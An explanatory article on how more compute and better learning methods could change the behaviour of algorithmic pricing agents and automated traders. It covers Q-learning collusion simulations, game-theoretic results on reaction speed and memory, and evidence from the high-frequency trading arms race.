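# How more computing power and better algorithms could change the strategies of automated traders and pricing systems

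## Automated traders, learning algorithms and how their behaviour is measured

An automated market participant is software that places orders or sets prices in a market without a person approving each action. Hotels and airlines have used such programs for decades, and online retail has made them common. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, cite a finding that more than a third of the vendors of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon had automated their pricing by 2015. Some of this software follows rules that people wrote, and some learns its own strategy from experience.

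More computing power and better learning methods could change the strategies of automated traders and pricing systems in several ways. Programs might compete harder and push prices towards cost, or they might settle at high prices that nobody agreed on. They might also trade to move a price and profit from how others react (market manipulation), or many might take the same action at once (herding).

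Almost everything known about learned strategies comes from simulated markets. Firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works, and researchers can infer little from a high price alone about what produced it. In a simulation, they can look up what a program would do in every possible situation, even ones that never arose. But simulations can be unrealistic. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) points out that most of these experiments use one method, Q-learning, although there is no evidence that firms use it widely to set prices.

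### Who writes the strategy

An article on ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, distinguishes pricing software that follows pre-specified instructions from software that learns from past data. In the first kind, a person writes the strategy, such as charging one cent less than the cheapest rival but never less than cost. Extra computing power makes such a rule run faster but does not change it. Many commercial systems fall between the two kinds. People write a model of demand, and the software fits it to past sales and then picks the most profitable price.

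In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error from rewards, which here are usually trading or sales profits. Programmers decide what the software observes, which actions it may take, what counts as a reward and how it updates its estimates, but they don't write the strategy, which the software develops through training. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) call algorithmic trading combined with reinforcement learning "AI-powered trading".

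A language-model agent is a large language model with a goal, market data and the ability to act. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) studies such agents as price setters. With these agents, it is hardest to say who devised the strategy, because the operator writes a few sentences of instruction and the developer trains the model for general purposes. The strategy may therefore come from a model that nobody trained to set prices in that market.

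### The roles in a market

In the pricing experiments, the participants are firms. Each firm posts a price for its product, customers choose what to buy, and the firm earns its margin on what it sells.

The economist Albert Kyle published a model of a financial market in 1985 with three kinds of participants. A market maker quotes prices at which it will buy and sell an asset. An informed speculator trades on private information about the asset's value. Noise traders buy or sell for reasons unrelated to its value, such as a need for cash. Yang (2025) identifies the simulated market in the paper by Dou and colleagues as a repeated and generalised version of this model. In Kyle's model, the market maker sees only the total of all orders and raises the price when that total shows net buying, so the noise traders' orders help hide the speculator's. A speculator who buys too much reveals the information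 and pays a higher price, which is why Dou and colleagues describe such markets as compelling investors to trade cautiously.

A momentum trader, or positive-feedback trader, buys after prices have risen and sells after they have fallen. Other traders can predict these orders, so anyone able to push a price up can expect momentum traders to push it further. This makes momentum traders important in *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026).

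### How Q-learning works

Q-learning keeps a table with one cell for every pair of situation and action. Each cell holds an estimate of the long-run profit from taking that action in that situation and choosing well afterwards.

The usual test market, which Calvano and colleagues set up, has two firms whose products each cost 1 to make. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

q₁ = e^((2−p₁)/0.25) / [e^((2−p₁)/0.25) + e^((2−p₂)/0.25) + 1]

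and earns (p₁ − 1)q₁. The 1 in the denominator stands for customers who buy from neither firm. Each program can choose among 15 prices, and the "situation" is the pair of prices from the previous period. That makes 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 225 × 15 = 3,375 cells. After every period the program changes one of them:

Q(s,a) ← (1−α)Q(s,a) + α[r + δ max Q(s′,a′)]

Here s is the situation, a is the action taken and r is the profit it brought. The next situation is s′, and max Q(s′,a′) is the largest estimate in the table for any action a′ available there. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future profit counts. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far one new observation moves the old estimate. The arrow means the right-hand side replaces the old estimate in the cell.

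Suppose α = 0.15, δ = 0.95 and both firms charged 1.70 last period. If they keep doing so, each earns 0.304 a period, which has a discounted value of 0.304/(1 − 0.95) = 6.08. Suppose the cell for cutting the price to 1.58 holds 5.80, and one firm's program tries the cut anyway. The rival is still at 1.70, so the cut brings a profit of 0.321. The best estimate in the new situation is only 5.60, because the rival has answered earlier cuts with cuts of its own. The value implied by this trial is 0.321 + 0.95 × 5.60 = 5.641, so the new estimate is 0.85 × 5.80 + 0.15 × 5.641 = 5.776. The estimate fell even though the cut raised profit that period. The rival's reaction affects the update only through the 5.60, and the program has no representation of a threat or a price war.

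The program has to explore, sometimes trying prices that its own table ranks lower, because the table starts with arbitrary numbers and a program that always took the highest-ranked action would never correct its errors about the others. In the simplest scheme, it picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. Calvano and colleagues let ε shrink over time as e^(−βt). With their representative value, β = 4 × 10⁻⁶, the program still prices at random about two-thirds of the time after 100,000 periods, and about 2% of the time after a million. Random pricing reduces profit in the short run, but on this schedule the program visits each cell about 20 times through random pricing alone.

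### Learning while others learn

Q-learning provably finds the best strategy for a single learner in an environment whose rules stay the same, provided that it explores enough and gradually stops exploring. The proof does not apply to a market with several learners, because the profit from a given price depends on what rivals charge, and their strategies are changing too. Old entries in the table reflect rivals' earlier strategies, and each program's experiments add noise to the others' data.

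Frick (2026) explains in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that a program cannot learn to collude against a rival that prices at random, because random prices neither punish a price cut nor reward restraint. Collusion can therefore form only once the programs are trying fewer alternatives, which is part of the reason the simulations take so long. At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle, meaning that neither program's preferred action in any situation had changed for 100,000 periods. Adding rivals slows learning further, because the table grows to around 50,000 cells with three firms and over 750,000 with four.

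No theorem guarantees that the programs settle, or that they settle on good replies to each other. Researchers have to check both afterwards.

### Benchmarks and the profit gain

Researchers judge whether prices are high by comparing them with two benchmarks. The competitive benchmark, called the one-shot Nash equilibrium, is the set of prices and profits that results when each participant maximises its own profit in a single round, given what the others do. These prices are above cost because the two products differ a little and each firm keeps some customers who prefer its own. The monopoly or cartel benchmark is what the participants would choose if they maximised their joint profit.

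In the test market Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, put the competitive price at about 1.473 and the monopoly price at about 1.925. The demand formula turns these into profits of 0.223 and 0.337 per firm. The profit gain places an observed average profit π between the competitive profit πN and the monopoly profit πM:

Δ = (π − πN)/(πM − πN)

If each firm earns 0.320 on average, Δ = (0.320 − 0.223)/(0.337 − 0.223) = 0.85, so the firms have captured 85% of the extra profit a cartel could earn over competition. Δ is zero when profits are at the competitive level and negative when they fall below it.

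These figures can mislead a reader in three ways. First, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso use an index of the same form but with prices in place of profits, and the two indices can give different values. When both firms charge 1.70, the price is half-way between the benchmarks and the price index is 0.50, but the profit gain is 0.71, because profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and flattens out near the monopoly price. Second, if the nearest permitted price is just above the competitive one, Δ can be about 0.12 even when the firms are competing fully. Third, untrained programs score above zero. Two programs that price at random reach a profit gain of about 0.40 in Frick's version of the market.

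The same benchmarks work for traders, as a simple example shows. Two speculators know that an asset is worth 12 more than its current price, and each unit they buy raises the price by 1. The example assumes that noise traders' orders average out and that the market maker's response stays fixed, though in the full model that response would change. If each speculator maximises its own profit, each buys 4 units, the price rises by 8 and each earns 4 × 4 = 16. If they act as a cartel, each buys 3 units, the price rises by only 6 and each earns 3 × 6 = 18. Buying more aggressively is therefore the traders' equivalent of undercutting among shops. The cartel's restraint also harms others who rely on the price, because it makes the price less informative: the price reflects half of what the speculators know instead of two-thirds. Economists call this property price informativeness.

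### High prices and tacit collusion

A profit gain above zero shows that profits are supracompetitive, or above the competitive benchmark, but it does not show collusion. Tacit collusion also requires that participants sustain those profits, without agreement or communication, because undercutting would provoke a response that makes it unprofitable.

In the test market, a firm that cuts its price from 1.70 to 1.58 gains 0.017 in that period. If the rival stays at 1.70 whatever happens, the firm can make this gain every period. But if the rival responds by dropping to the competitive price, and both firms earn 0.223 for one period before going back to 1.70, the firm that made the cut loses 0.081, or 0.077 after discounting. That is more than four times what it gained, so even a one-period punishment is enough to make the cut unprofitable.

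*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that simple systems which estimate demand and then choose a price can end up charging above the competitive level without any logic for punishing rivals. Calvano and colleagues describe one way this can happen, in which a program ignores competitors when it estimates demand, underestimates how sensitive customers are to price, and charges too much. Frick reports that proximal policy optimisation, a modern learning method, reached profit gains above 80% in around 5,000 periods by pricing high regardless of what the rival did. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), a survey, reduces the possible causes of high prices to two, learned tit-for-tat and statistical mistakes.

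To tell them apart, experimenters usually switch learning off and force one program to undercut its rival for a single period. If the rival cuts its price and the undercutter ends up with less discounted profit than before, they infer that the rival punished it. Language-model agents have no table to inspect, so *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) applies similar checks, including whether the agents' reasoning mentions the risk of a price war.

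Researchers disagree about how much the forced undercut proves. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran it on 1,024 pairs of Q-learners, and the undercut was unprofitable in 92% of them. They then held each rival's strategy fixed and computed the best possible plan against it, which could involve deviating for many periods. This plan raised profit by 17.5% on average. By the strict definition, most of these pairs were not colluding, because a profitable deviation existed that neither program had ever tried. That standard seems right for judging whether high prices would survive a more capable opponent. A participant able to find the more profitable plan would have a reason to break the arrangement, so greater capability could lower prices as well as raise them. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) warns of the opposite error, that tests which look for punishment can miss some supracompetitive pricing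 by Q-learners altogether.

Researchers define collusion by algorithms differently. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* applies "algorithmic collusion" to any outcome in which prices exceed the competitive level, while Calvano and colleagues reserve "collusion" for high prices sustained by a scheme of rewards and punishments. Customers pay the same in both cases, but the remedy may well differ, because a regulator can deter threats of punishment only where the algorithms rely on them.

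### Compute and algorithmic progress

Compute is the amount of calculation available to train or run an algorithm. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods, which lets an algorithm perform as well with less compute or better with the same amount. A firm with enough money can buy more compute, but better methods have to come from research.

Learning algorithms in markets also need experience, which is often scarcer than computing power or better algorithms. The Q-learners of Calvano and colleagues took only a few seconds of processor time per session to train, but they needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of pricing. If prices change once an hour, a million rounds take 114 years, and a faster processor does not shorten this because the program must wait for customers to respond. More computing power helps here only if the firm can first train its program in a simulated market, and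 the result then depends on how closely the simulated rivals resemble the real ones. Financial markets are less constrained, since millions of interactions can fit into days or even hours.

A better method can directly reduce the amount of experience an algorithm needs. Frick replaced the table with soft actor-critic, a method in which neural networks estimate the value of actions and choose the price. A table stores 1.58 and 1.62 as unrelated entries, whereas a network that learns about one price also adjusts its estimates for nearby prices. The method also explores more where its estimates are poor. The time needed fell from about one million periods to about 50,000, which is roughly six years at one period an hour. But the average profit gain was only about 30%, less than random pricing gives, and a one-period undercut was unprofitable in just 36% of the tests. The method also does more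 calculation per period than updating one table cell, so Frick measured a saving in experience, not in compute.

More compute or better methods can give a participant several distinct advantages:

- Faster reaction. A program that answers a price cut sooner leaves the undercutter less time to profit from it. What the program sees matters as well. In the simulations of *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), where programs do not all update at the same moment, collusion held up much better when they responded to the rival's current price than when they responded to its average price since their own last update.
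- Longer memory. Remembering two periods instead of one raises the number of situations in the test market from 225 to 50,625. A table that size takes very long to fill, and a neural network can get by without visiting every entry.
- A wider search of strategies. With 100 permitted prices instead of 15, the table has a million cells. Calvano and colleagues found a profit gain of 70% in that case, against 85% in their baseline, but they had not lengthened the exploration to match.
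- A longer planning horizon. Ordinary Q-learning can value the future highly and still discover the consequences of an action only by running into them. A planning algorithm works out how its present actions will change later market conditions before it chooses. Goldstein (2026), in a presentation to a European Central Bank forum, contrasts such planning with "reactive" Q-learning.
- Better models of rivals. Basic Q-learning has none, and treats a competitor's prices as one more feature of the surroundings. A program that can predict its rival's response could use the prediction to cooperate with it or to take advantage of it.

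The outcome also depends on whether one participant has the advantage or all of them do. The review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021) describes an experiment in which a neural-network version of Q-learning seemed to learn to collude more quickly than the classical version. When the experimenters set the two versions against each other, they did not collude, and the neural-network version exploited the classical one.

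## What game theory predicts when players react faster, remember more and plan further ahead

Game theorists had worked out much of how speed and memory affect collusion before software learned to set prices. They found that reacting faster helps firms collude when they can see each other's prices, but can make collusion impossible when they can't. A player with more memory may be able to break a cooperative arrangement that a simpler player would have kept.

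### When rivals can see each other's actions

Suppose two firms meet in the same market period after period. Each earns πC per period while both keep prices high. A firm that undercuts alone earns πD until its rival responds, and both earn πN per period once they go back to competing. If a single undercut ends the arrangement for good, colluding is worth πC/(1−δ) and undercutting is worth πD + δπN/(1−δ), where δ is the discount factor. Colluding is at least as profitable when

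δ ≥ (πD − πC)/(πD − πN)

With profits of 18 for undercutting, 10 for colluding and 6 for competing, the threshold is (18 − 10)/(18 − 6) = 2/3.

Reaction time affects the discount factor, δ. If the rival takes τ years to respond and the annual discount rate is r, then δ = e^(−rτ). At a 10% discount rate, δ falls to 2/3 only if the rival takes about four years to respond (τ = ln(1.5)/0.10). Even at 100%, which might suit a product that will soon be obsolete, δ takes nearly five months to fall that far.

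A manager who checks prices once a week is therefore fast enough to deter undercutting. If the three profits are annual rates, a week of undercutting gains 8/52, or about 0.15, and the permanent loss of 4 a year that follows is equivalent to losing 40 today. Software that responds in a millisecond removes the gain of 0.15, which was already too small to make undercutting worthwhile.

Speed matters more when price wars are temporary. A firm gains 8 per unit of time by undercutting and loses 4 per unit of time in a price war, so the war has to last about twice as long as the reaction took to cancel the gain. A firm that needs a week to respond must keep fighting for about two weeks, while a program that responds within an hour can stop after about two hours. Fast programs therefore lose less profit when they punish undercutting, and a price war that starts by mistake does less damage.

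In simulations, a programmer usually sets δ directly. A value of 0.95 per period exceeds the threshold of 2/3 whether a period represents a second or a year, so these experiments provide little evidence about the effects of reaction speed unless their designers vary it.

### When rivals see only a noisy price

The calculation changes when firms cannot see what their rivals did. *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) models two producers of an identical good. Each chooses how much to supply and cannot observe the other's output. Both see the market price, which depends on total supply and random shocks, so a low price may mean that the rival cheated or that demand was weak. The firms can deter cheating by starting a price war whenever the price falls below a cutoff, but they will sometimes start one when neither has cheated.

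Shortening the time between decisions reduces what a firm can gain by cheating before the other firm responds. It also means that each decision is based on less information, because a price averaged over a minute is much noisier than one averaged over a day. Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that the loss of information has the larger effect, so the highest profit the firms can sustain falls to the competitive level as the time between decisions shrinks towards zero.

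False alarms become much more frequent when firms make decisions more often. Suppose, for example, that cheating lowers the day's average price by one standard deviation of the noise, and that firms will not cheat if doing so raises the daily chance of a price war by 10 percentage points. If the firms decide once a day, they can start a war whenever the price falls more than about 2.2 standard deviations below normal. Two firms that never cheat will then start a war by mistake about once every 73 days. If they decide every hour and keep the same daily deterrent, mistaken wars occur about every eight days. If they decide every minute, mistaken wars occur about once a day.

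Watching prices every minute but judging only the daily average doesn't solve the problem, as Sannikov and Skrzypacz explain. A firm that sees a high price in the morning knows that a price war is now unlikely, so it can oversupply in the afternoon. A firm that sees a low price would have to cut its output to prevent a war, but it expects its rival to share that cost, so both oversupply in the first place. Firms that decide only once a day avoid this because they cannot act on the morning's price.

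Compensation payments between the firms do not sustain collusion either. The price depends on total supply, so the firms cannot tell from it which of them cheated, and a payment that discourages one firm from oversupplying encourages the other to do so.

The reversal depends on information arriving continuously and without sudden events, firms being able to respond to it quickly, and the signals depending only on total supply. If a sudden piece of bad news can reveal cheating, some collusion survives however fast the firms are, because they can wait for the news instead of acting on small price movements. Patience and speed both raise δ, but they have different effects here. If the time between decisions is fixed, firms that care enough about the future can get close to full collusion. Collusion is typically most profitable at some intermediate speed.

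Sannikov and Skrzypacz point to a real cartel that ran into this difficulty. Producers of lysine, an amino acid, first tried to hold a target price, but when prices fell they could not tell who was responsible. They then had their trade association collect each company's output every month, and agreed that any company that sold more than its allotment would buy lysine from those that had sold less. The monthly figures arrived more slowly than price information, but they showed which company had cheated. A laboratory experiment also gives the theory some support. Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, in *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, varied how long participants had to wait before changing their output, and found that quick reaction no longer helped collusion when price information was noisy.

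Online shops can usually see each other's posted prices, so they are closer to the first case. Traders in a market like Kyle's are closer to the second, because everyone's orders move a single price. Even so, some simulated speculators have learned price triggers of this kind.

### Memory and the last round

Planning ahead can destroy cooperation when the players know which round will be the last. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either cooperates (here, by keeping prices high) or defects (by undercutting). In the version in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets nothing.

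Suppose they play 100 rounds. Both defect in round 100 because nothing follows it. Cooperation in round 99 therefore cannot be rewarded in round 100, so both defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so each player ends up with 100 instead of 300.

Abraham Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) showed that players can sustain cooperation if the complexity of their strategies is limited. His players are finite automata, machines with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies an action, and the opponent's action determines which state comes next. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, needs only two states.

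*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) explains that the most profitable reply to tit-for-tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. Over 100 rounds this earns 99 × 3 + 4 = 301, one more than cooperating throughout. But a machine needs 100 states to play this strategy, because its opponent keeps cooperating until the machine defects, so only the machine's own state can distinguish one round from another. A machine with 99 states must repeat a state by round 100, so it cannot defect for the first time in that round. Defecting from round 99 onwards earns 98 × 3 + 4 + 1 = 299, less than the 300 from cooperating throughout. Two tit-for-tat machines limited to at most 99 states each are therefore in equilibrium, meaning that neither could gain by switching strategy.

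A machine with 100 states can count the rounds and gain the extra point by defecting in round 100. If its opponent can count too, the opponent does better by defecting in round 99, which gives the first machine a reason to defect in round 98, and so on back through the earlier rounds.

Some cooperation is still possible with larger machines. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* shows that, for any whole number k and a long enough game of T rounds, machines with between T^(1/k) and T^k states have an equilibrium with payoffs within 1/k of full cooperation. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois, *Rationality and Complexity*, describe one way to build such an equilibrium. The machines first exchange arbitrary moves that each must memorise and later play back, which fills the memory they would need for counting rounds. Any mistake triggers permanent defection. *Time and the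 Prisoner's Dilemma* objects that this kind of pattern would collapse under noise. Real pricing systems seem unlikely to sustain one.

*Computer Science and Game Theory* (Halpern, 2008) reports that if both machines have at least 2^(n−1) states in a game of n rounds, the only equilibrium is to defect every time. For 100 rounds that is 2^99 states, or about 6 × 10^29. A computer needs 99 bits of memory, about 13 bytes, to have that many states, and counting to 100 takes only seven bits. A lack of memory is therefore unlikely to stop modern software from exploiting a known last round in a short game.

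*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* notes that a player may prefer to cooperate to the end if using extra memory to keep track of the rounds lowers its payoff, because the gain from one final defection is small and comes late. Most markets also have no last round that everyone knows in advance, so the result matters more where there is a fixed end, such as the expiry of a futures contract.

### How much larger a machine must be to exploit another

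In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses, so the players can't both gain from cooperation as they can in the prisoner's dilemma. Extra memory is therefore useful only for exploiting the opponent. Ben-Porath's *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1993) examines how much extra memory that takes.

In matching pennies, a simple case, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. A player who chooses at random breaks even on average. A machine with 100 states can get close to this by picking a random sequence of 100 choices at the start and repeating it for ever. An opponent that identified the sequence could win every round, but there are 2^100 possible sequences, or about 10^30.

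Ben-Porath proves that when both machines are large, one that is only polynomially larger, such as one with 100² or 100³ states against one with 100, gains almost nothing in the long run. Neyman shows that an exponentially larger machine can win almost every round. In his proof, the larger machine guesses the opponent's sequence of moves, plays against that guess, and tries another when it fails. In matching pennies, the number of rounds the proof allows for this search also grows exponentially, roughly as 2^n for an opponent with n states. More memory alone would not shorten the search, so the time it takes could protect the smaller machine even when the larger one has ample memory.

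The smaller machine is protected because its opponent doesn't know which sequence it chose. An opponent who knows the sequence can exploit it with a machine of the same size. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found more profitable replies to trained Q-learners because they could read the rival's table. A trader that obtains or works out a competitor's algorithm may therefore have a greater advantage than one that only buys more computing power.

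### A faster rival can raise prices without collusion

In the cases so far, extra speed or memory changed which outcomes players could sustain by threats, or how well they could exploit each other. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) shows that a difference in speed between firms can raise prices even when no firm punishes another.

Suppose two firms have no costs, and each sells 28 − p + (2/3)p′ units, where p is its own price and p′ is its rival's. If both set prices at the same moment, each charges 21 and earns 441. Now suppose one firm can change its price only once a week, while the other has software that responds within the hour by choosing whatever price is then most profitable. The slower firm knows this. If it raised its price to 24 and the rival stayed at 21, its profit would fall to 432. But the rival's most profitable response is to raise its own price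 to 22, which brings the slower firm's profit to 448. The slower firm therefore charges 24, and the faster firm charges 22 and earns 484.

Both firms charge higher prices and earn more than before. The faster firm charges less than its rival and earns more. Each firm is doing what is best for itself given how the other behaves, and prices are still far from the 42 that a cartel would charge. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) explains that the slower firm has less reason to compete on price because it knows its rival can respond quickly to any cut.

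In a 2021 version of their paper, Brown and MacKay looked for this pattern in the hourly prices of allergy drugs at five large American online retailers between April 2018 and October 2019. Two of the retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily and two weekly. When one of the weekly retailers changed the price of a product, the two fastest changed their own prices for it 13% and 34% more often than usual over the next three days. The daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one for identical products, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

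These real prices fit the model, but they come from only five retailers, which may differ in other ways. A pharmacy chain's customers might care less about price than Amazon's do, for example. Brown and MacKay also fitted a model of demand to the data and used it to simulate what would happen if all five set prices simultaneously. They estimated that the differences in technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and reduced consumers' benefit by 4%, though these figures depend on the model.

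The advantage need not disappear as technology spreads. In the model, each firm gains by being either faster or slower than its rival, so firms have a reason to keep different speeds. Prices can also rise when every firm has fast software. In the example above, a firm whose rival automatically matches its price can't win customers by undercutting, so its best price is 42, the cartel level. MacKay and Brown told the UK's competition authority that fast algorithms could support collusive prices without collusive strategies. The software follows a fixed rule and does not need to detect cheating or start a price war, although instantly matching every price cut could be seen as an implicit threat.

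This effect may make ordinary collusion harder. If algorithms raise the profit firms earn when they compete, a return to competition is a weaker punishment. In the earlier example, raising competitive profit from 6 to 8 raises the threshold for δ from 2/3 to 0.8.

### What an equilibrium leaves out

All these results describe equilibria, but they do not show how players reach one, or which one they reach when there are several. Two firms with δ above 2/3 can sustain high prices, but competing in every period is also an equilibrium. Finding an equilibrium can also be hard. Halpern reports that the general problem belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe cannot be solved efficiently.

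Simple pricing software may not be in equilibrium. Brown and MacKay describe two Amazon sellers of the same book. One set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other at 1.270589 times the first's, so each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%. The book eventually cost nearly $24 million. Neither seller could have wanted this, and a theory that assumes sensible strategies would not have predicted it.

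Simulated evolution shows a less extreme version of the problem. In *Finite automata play repeated prisoner's dilemma with information*, a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the more successful strategies, started with machines that mostly defected and ended with machines that mostly cooperated. When the experimenters penalised larger machines, cooperation broke down. This is compatible with Neyman's theorem, which shows only that simpler machines can cooperate more, not that they will.

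In the simulations in Nachbar's *Evolution in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, defecting strategies eventually drove out cooperation, as the backward reasoning predicts, but partial cooperation could last a long time first. The same may happen with learning software, because Q-learners settle so slowly that a real market could change many times before they finish.

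## The race for speed and computing power among trading firms

Competition for faster machines has already changed how trading firms trade. In about a decade, firms went from measuring their reaction times in milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to microseconds (millionths), according to *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021). The extra speed made it profitable to trade against a price before whoever posted it could withdraw it. Firms are now also buying large amounts of computing power to train models that predict prices, and this may affect markets quite differently.

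### Trading against a stale quote

Suppose a market maker offers to sell 1,000 units of an S&P 500 index fund at 100.02 each. The price of futures on the same index, which trade in Chicago, suddenly rises, making each unit of the fund worth 100.06. The market maker's offer is now stale, meaning it reflects old information. The market maker sends the exchange a message to cancel it, while other fast traders send orders to buy at 100.02.

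The exchange processes messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If the market maker's cancellation arrives first, nobody trades. If a buy order arrives first, the cancellation fails because the units have already been sold. The buyer gains 0.04 on each of 1,000 units, or 40, and the market maker loses 40. Economists call this latency arbitrage, and traders often call it sniping.

Unlike the speculator in Kyle's model, who profits from knowing something that others don't, a latency arbitrageur needs no private information, since every fast trader can see the futures price move. Giving everyone identical machines would not remove the profit, because the exchange still has to process one message first. If the market maker and four other firms are equally fast, the market maker wins only one race in five and loses 32 per jump on average. It has to recover that loss from ordinary investors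 by widening the spread, the gap between the prices at which it buys and sells.

Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, describes the race for speed as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two firms share 10 a year from sniping, and a faster connection costs 3 a year. If neither buys it, each earns 5. If only one buys it, that firm earns 10 − 3 = 7 and its rival earns nothing. If both buy it, each earns 5 − 3 = 2. Buying is better whatever the rival does, so both firms buy the connection and neither gains an advantage.

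Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied the real version of this trade, between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the index. The two prices normally move together, but over intervals of a millisecond the correlation disappears and brief gaps open between them. According to a Richmond Fed summary, the median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011, but the opportunities remained just as profitable.

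Competition between arbitrageurs shortened the time price gaps stayed open, but it did not have the expected effect of shrinking the gaps until they were not worth exploiting. In the example above, the winner gains 40 whether it needs 97 milliseconds or 7, because the gain depends on how far the futures price jumped. Faster machines changed which firms made the money and how much they spent to get it, but not the total available.

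### Races on the London Stock Exchange

Ordinary market data leave out orders that fail, so they do not show when a trader has lost a race. Aquilina and colleagues obtained every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange about the shares of 350 large companies over 43 trading days in the autumn of 2015. They counted an event as a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel an offer at the same price at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed.

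The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the 100 largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have come close enough together to look like a race. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly after the loser's but got ahead because of random delays inside the exchange.

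Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares. The average race was worth only about £2, and about a fifth of races showed a loss one second later. Six firms accounted for 82% of race wins and 87% of race losses, which suggests that only a small group was fast enough to compete and that chance often decided which of them won.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that latency arbitrage costs investors roughly 0.5 basis points, or £50 on a trade of £1 million, and that eliminating it would reduce the cost of trading by 17%. A household saving for retirement would hardly notice the difference, but a large fund would. The profits came to about £60 million a year for all British shares. For the world's stock markets, they estimate about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together two messages must be to count as racing. The global figure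 is much less certain than the British one because they assume that other exchanges resemble London in 2015.

### How market makers adapted

Some market makers became fast enough to race. Two of the six leading firms in London supplied 31% of the volume that traders took in races and made 61% of the successful cancellations, while also sniping other firms' quotes. The other four mostly sniped, winning 54% of the races but supplying only 11% of that volume.

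Cancelling in time was still difficult, and cancellations won only about 10% of races. Firms outside the top six supplied 58% of the volume traded in races, so in much of the sniping, very fast firms traded against slower ones.

A slow market maker can stay in business despite losing every race. In the example, it loses 40 at each jump, while a fast market maker loses 32 on average. But a fast firm that posts the quote gives up the chance to snipe it, which is worth 40/5 = 8. Posting therefore costs either firm 40 per jump, and both need the same spread to make it worthwhile. Aquilina and colleagues derive this result in a model and use it to explain why slow firms continue to post quotes.

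Automation has also benefited investors. Aldridge cites research in which algorithmic trading narrowed spreads and made quotes more informative. But most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms competed over microseconds. Later gains in speed may have helped investors much less.

Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then execute them together at a single price. Arriving a microsecond earlier would bring no advantage, and traders who wanted the stale offer would have to outbid each other for it. The drawback, as Aldridge explains, is that no price can form between auctions. When the Taiwan Stock Exchange switched from frequent auctions to continuous trading in 2020, shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices became more efficient, although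 faster traders captured more of the gains. The American exchange IEX instead delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds. An exchange's rules therefore partly determine how much a firm gains from faster hardware.

### Growth in compute and what trading firms spend

Sniping rewards a quick reaction to an obvious price change. To predict less obvious changes, firms train models on large clusters of graphics processors, which don't have to be near an exchange.

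In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train leading AI models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Its researchers also estimated, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Over two years, that would reduce the compute needed by a factor of between three and 28. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, from 2025, attributes most of the improvement to methods that help mainly at large scale, and concludes that small models have gained far less. In 2025 Epoch AI also found that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance had been falling by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the task.

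Trading firms disclose little about their own machines. In April 2026 Jane Street, an American trading firm, agreed to spend roughly $6 billion with CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, and bought $1 billion of CoreWeave's shares. Jane Street describes its work as training "large, complex models on massive volumes of noisy data" in Verdict's *Jane Street commits $6bn to CoreWeave AI cloud partnership*. It has not published details of its own data centres, but it was seeking engineers with experience of graphics-processor clusters that draw several megawatts, according to ServerNews' Russian-language article *Trading company Jane Street to buy $6bn of CoreWeave AI cloud capacity*.

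G-Research, a London trading firm, claims to have one of the most powerful computing resources in the world. Its head of academic outreach made the claim in The Business Times' *Quant firms are racing to fund PhDs, build labs* while explaining why researchers might choose the firm over an AI laboratory. XTX Markets and Hudson River Trading, two other large trading firms, have dedicated AI laboratories.

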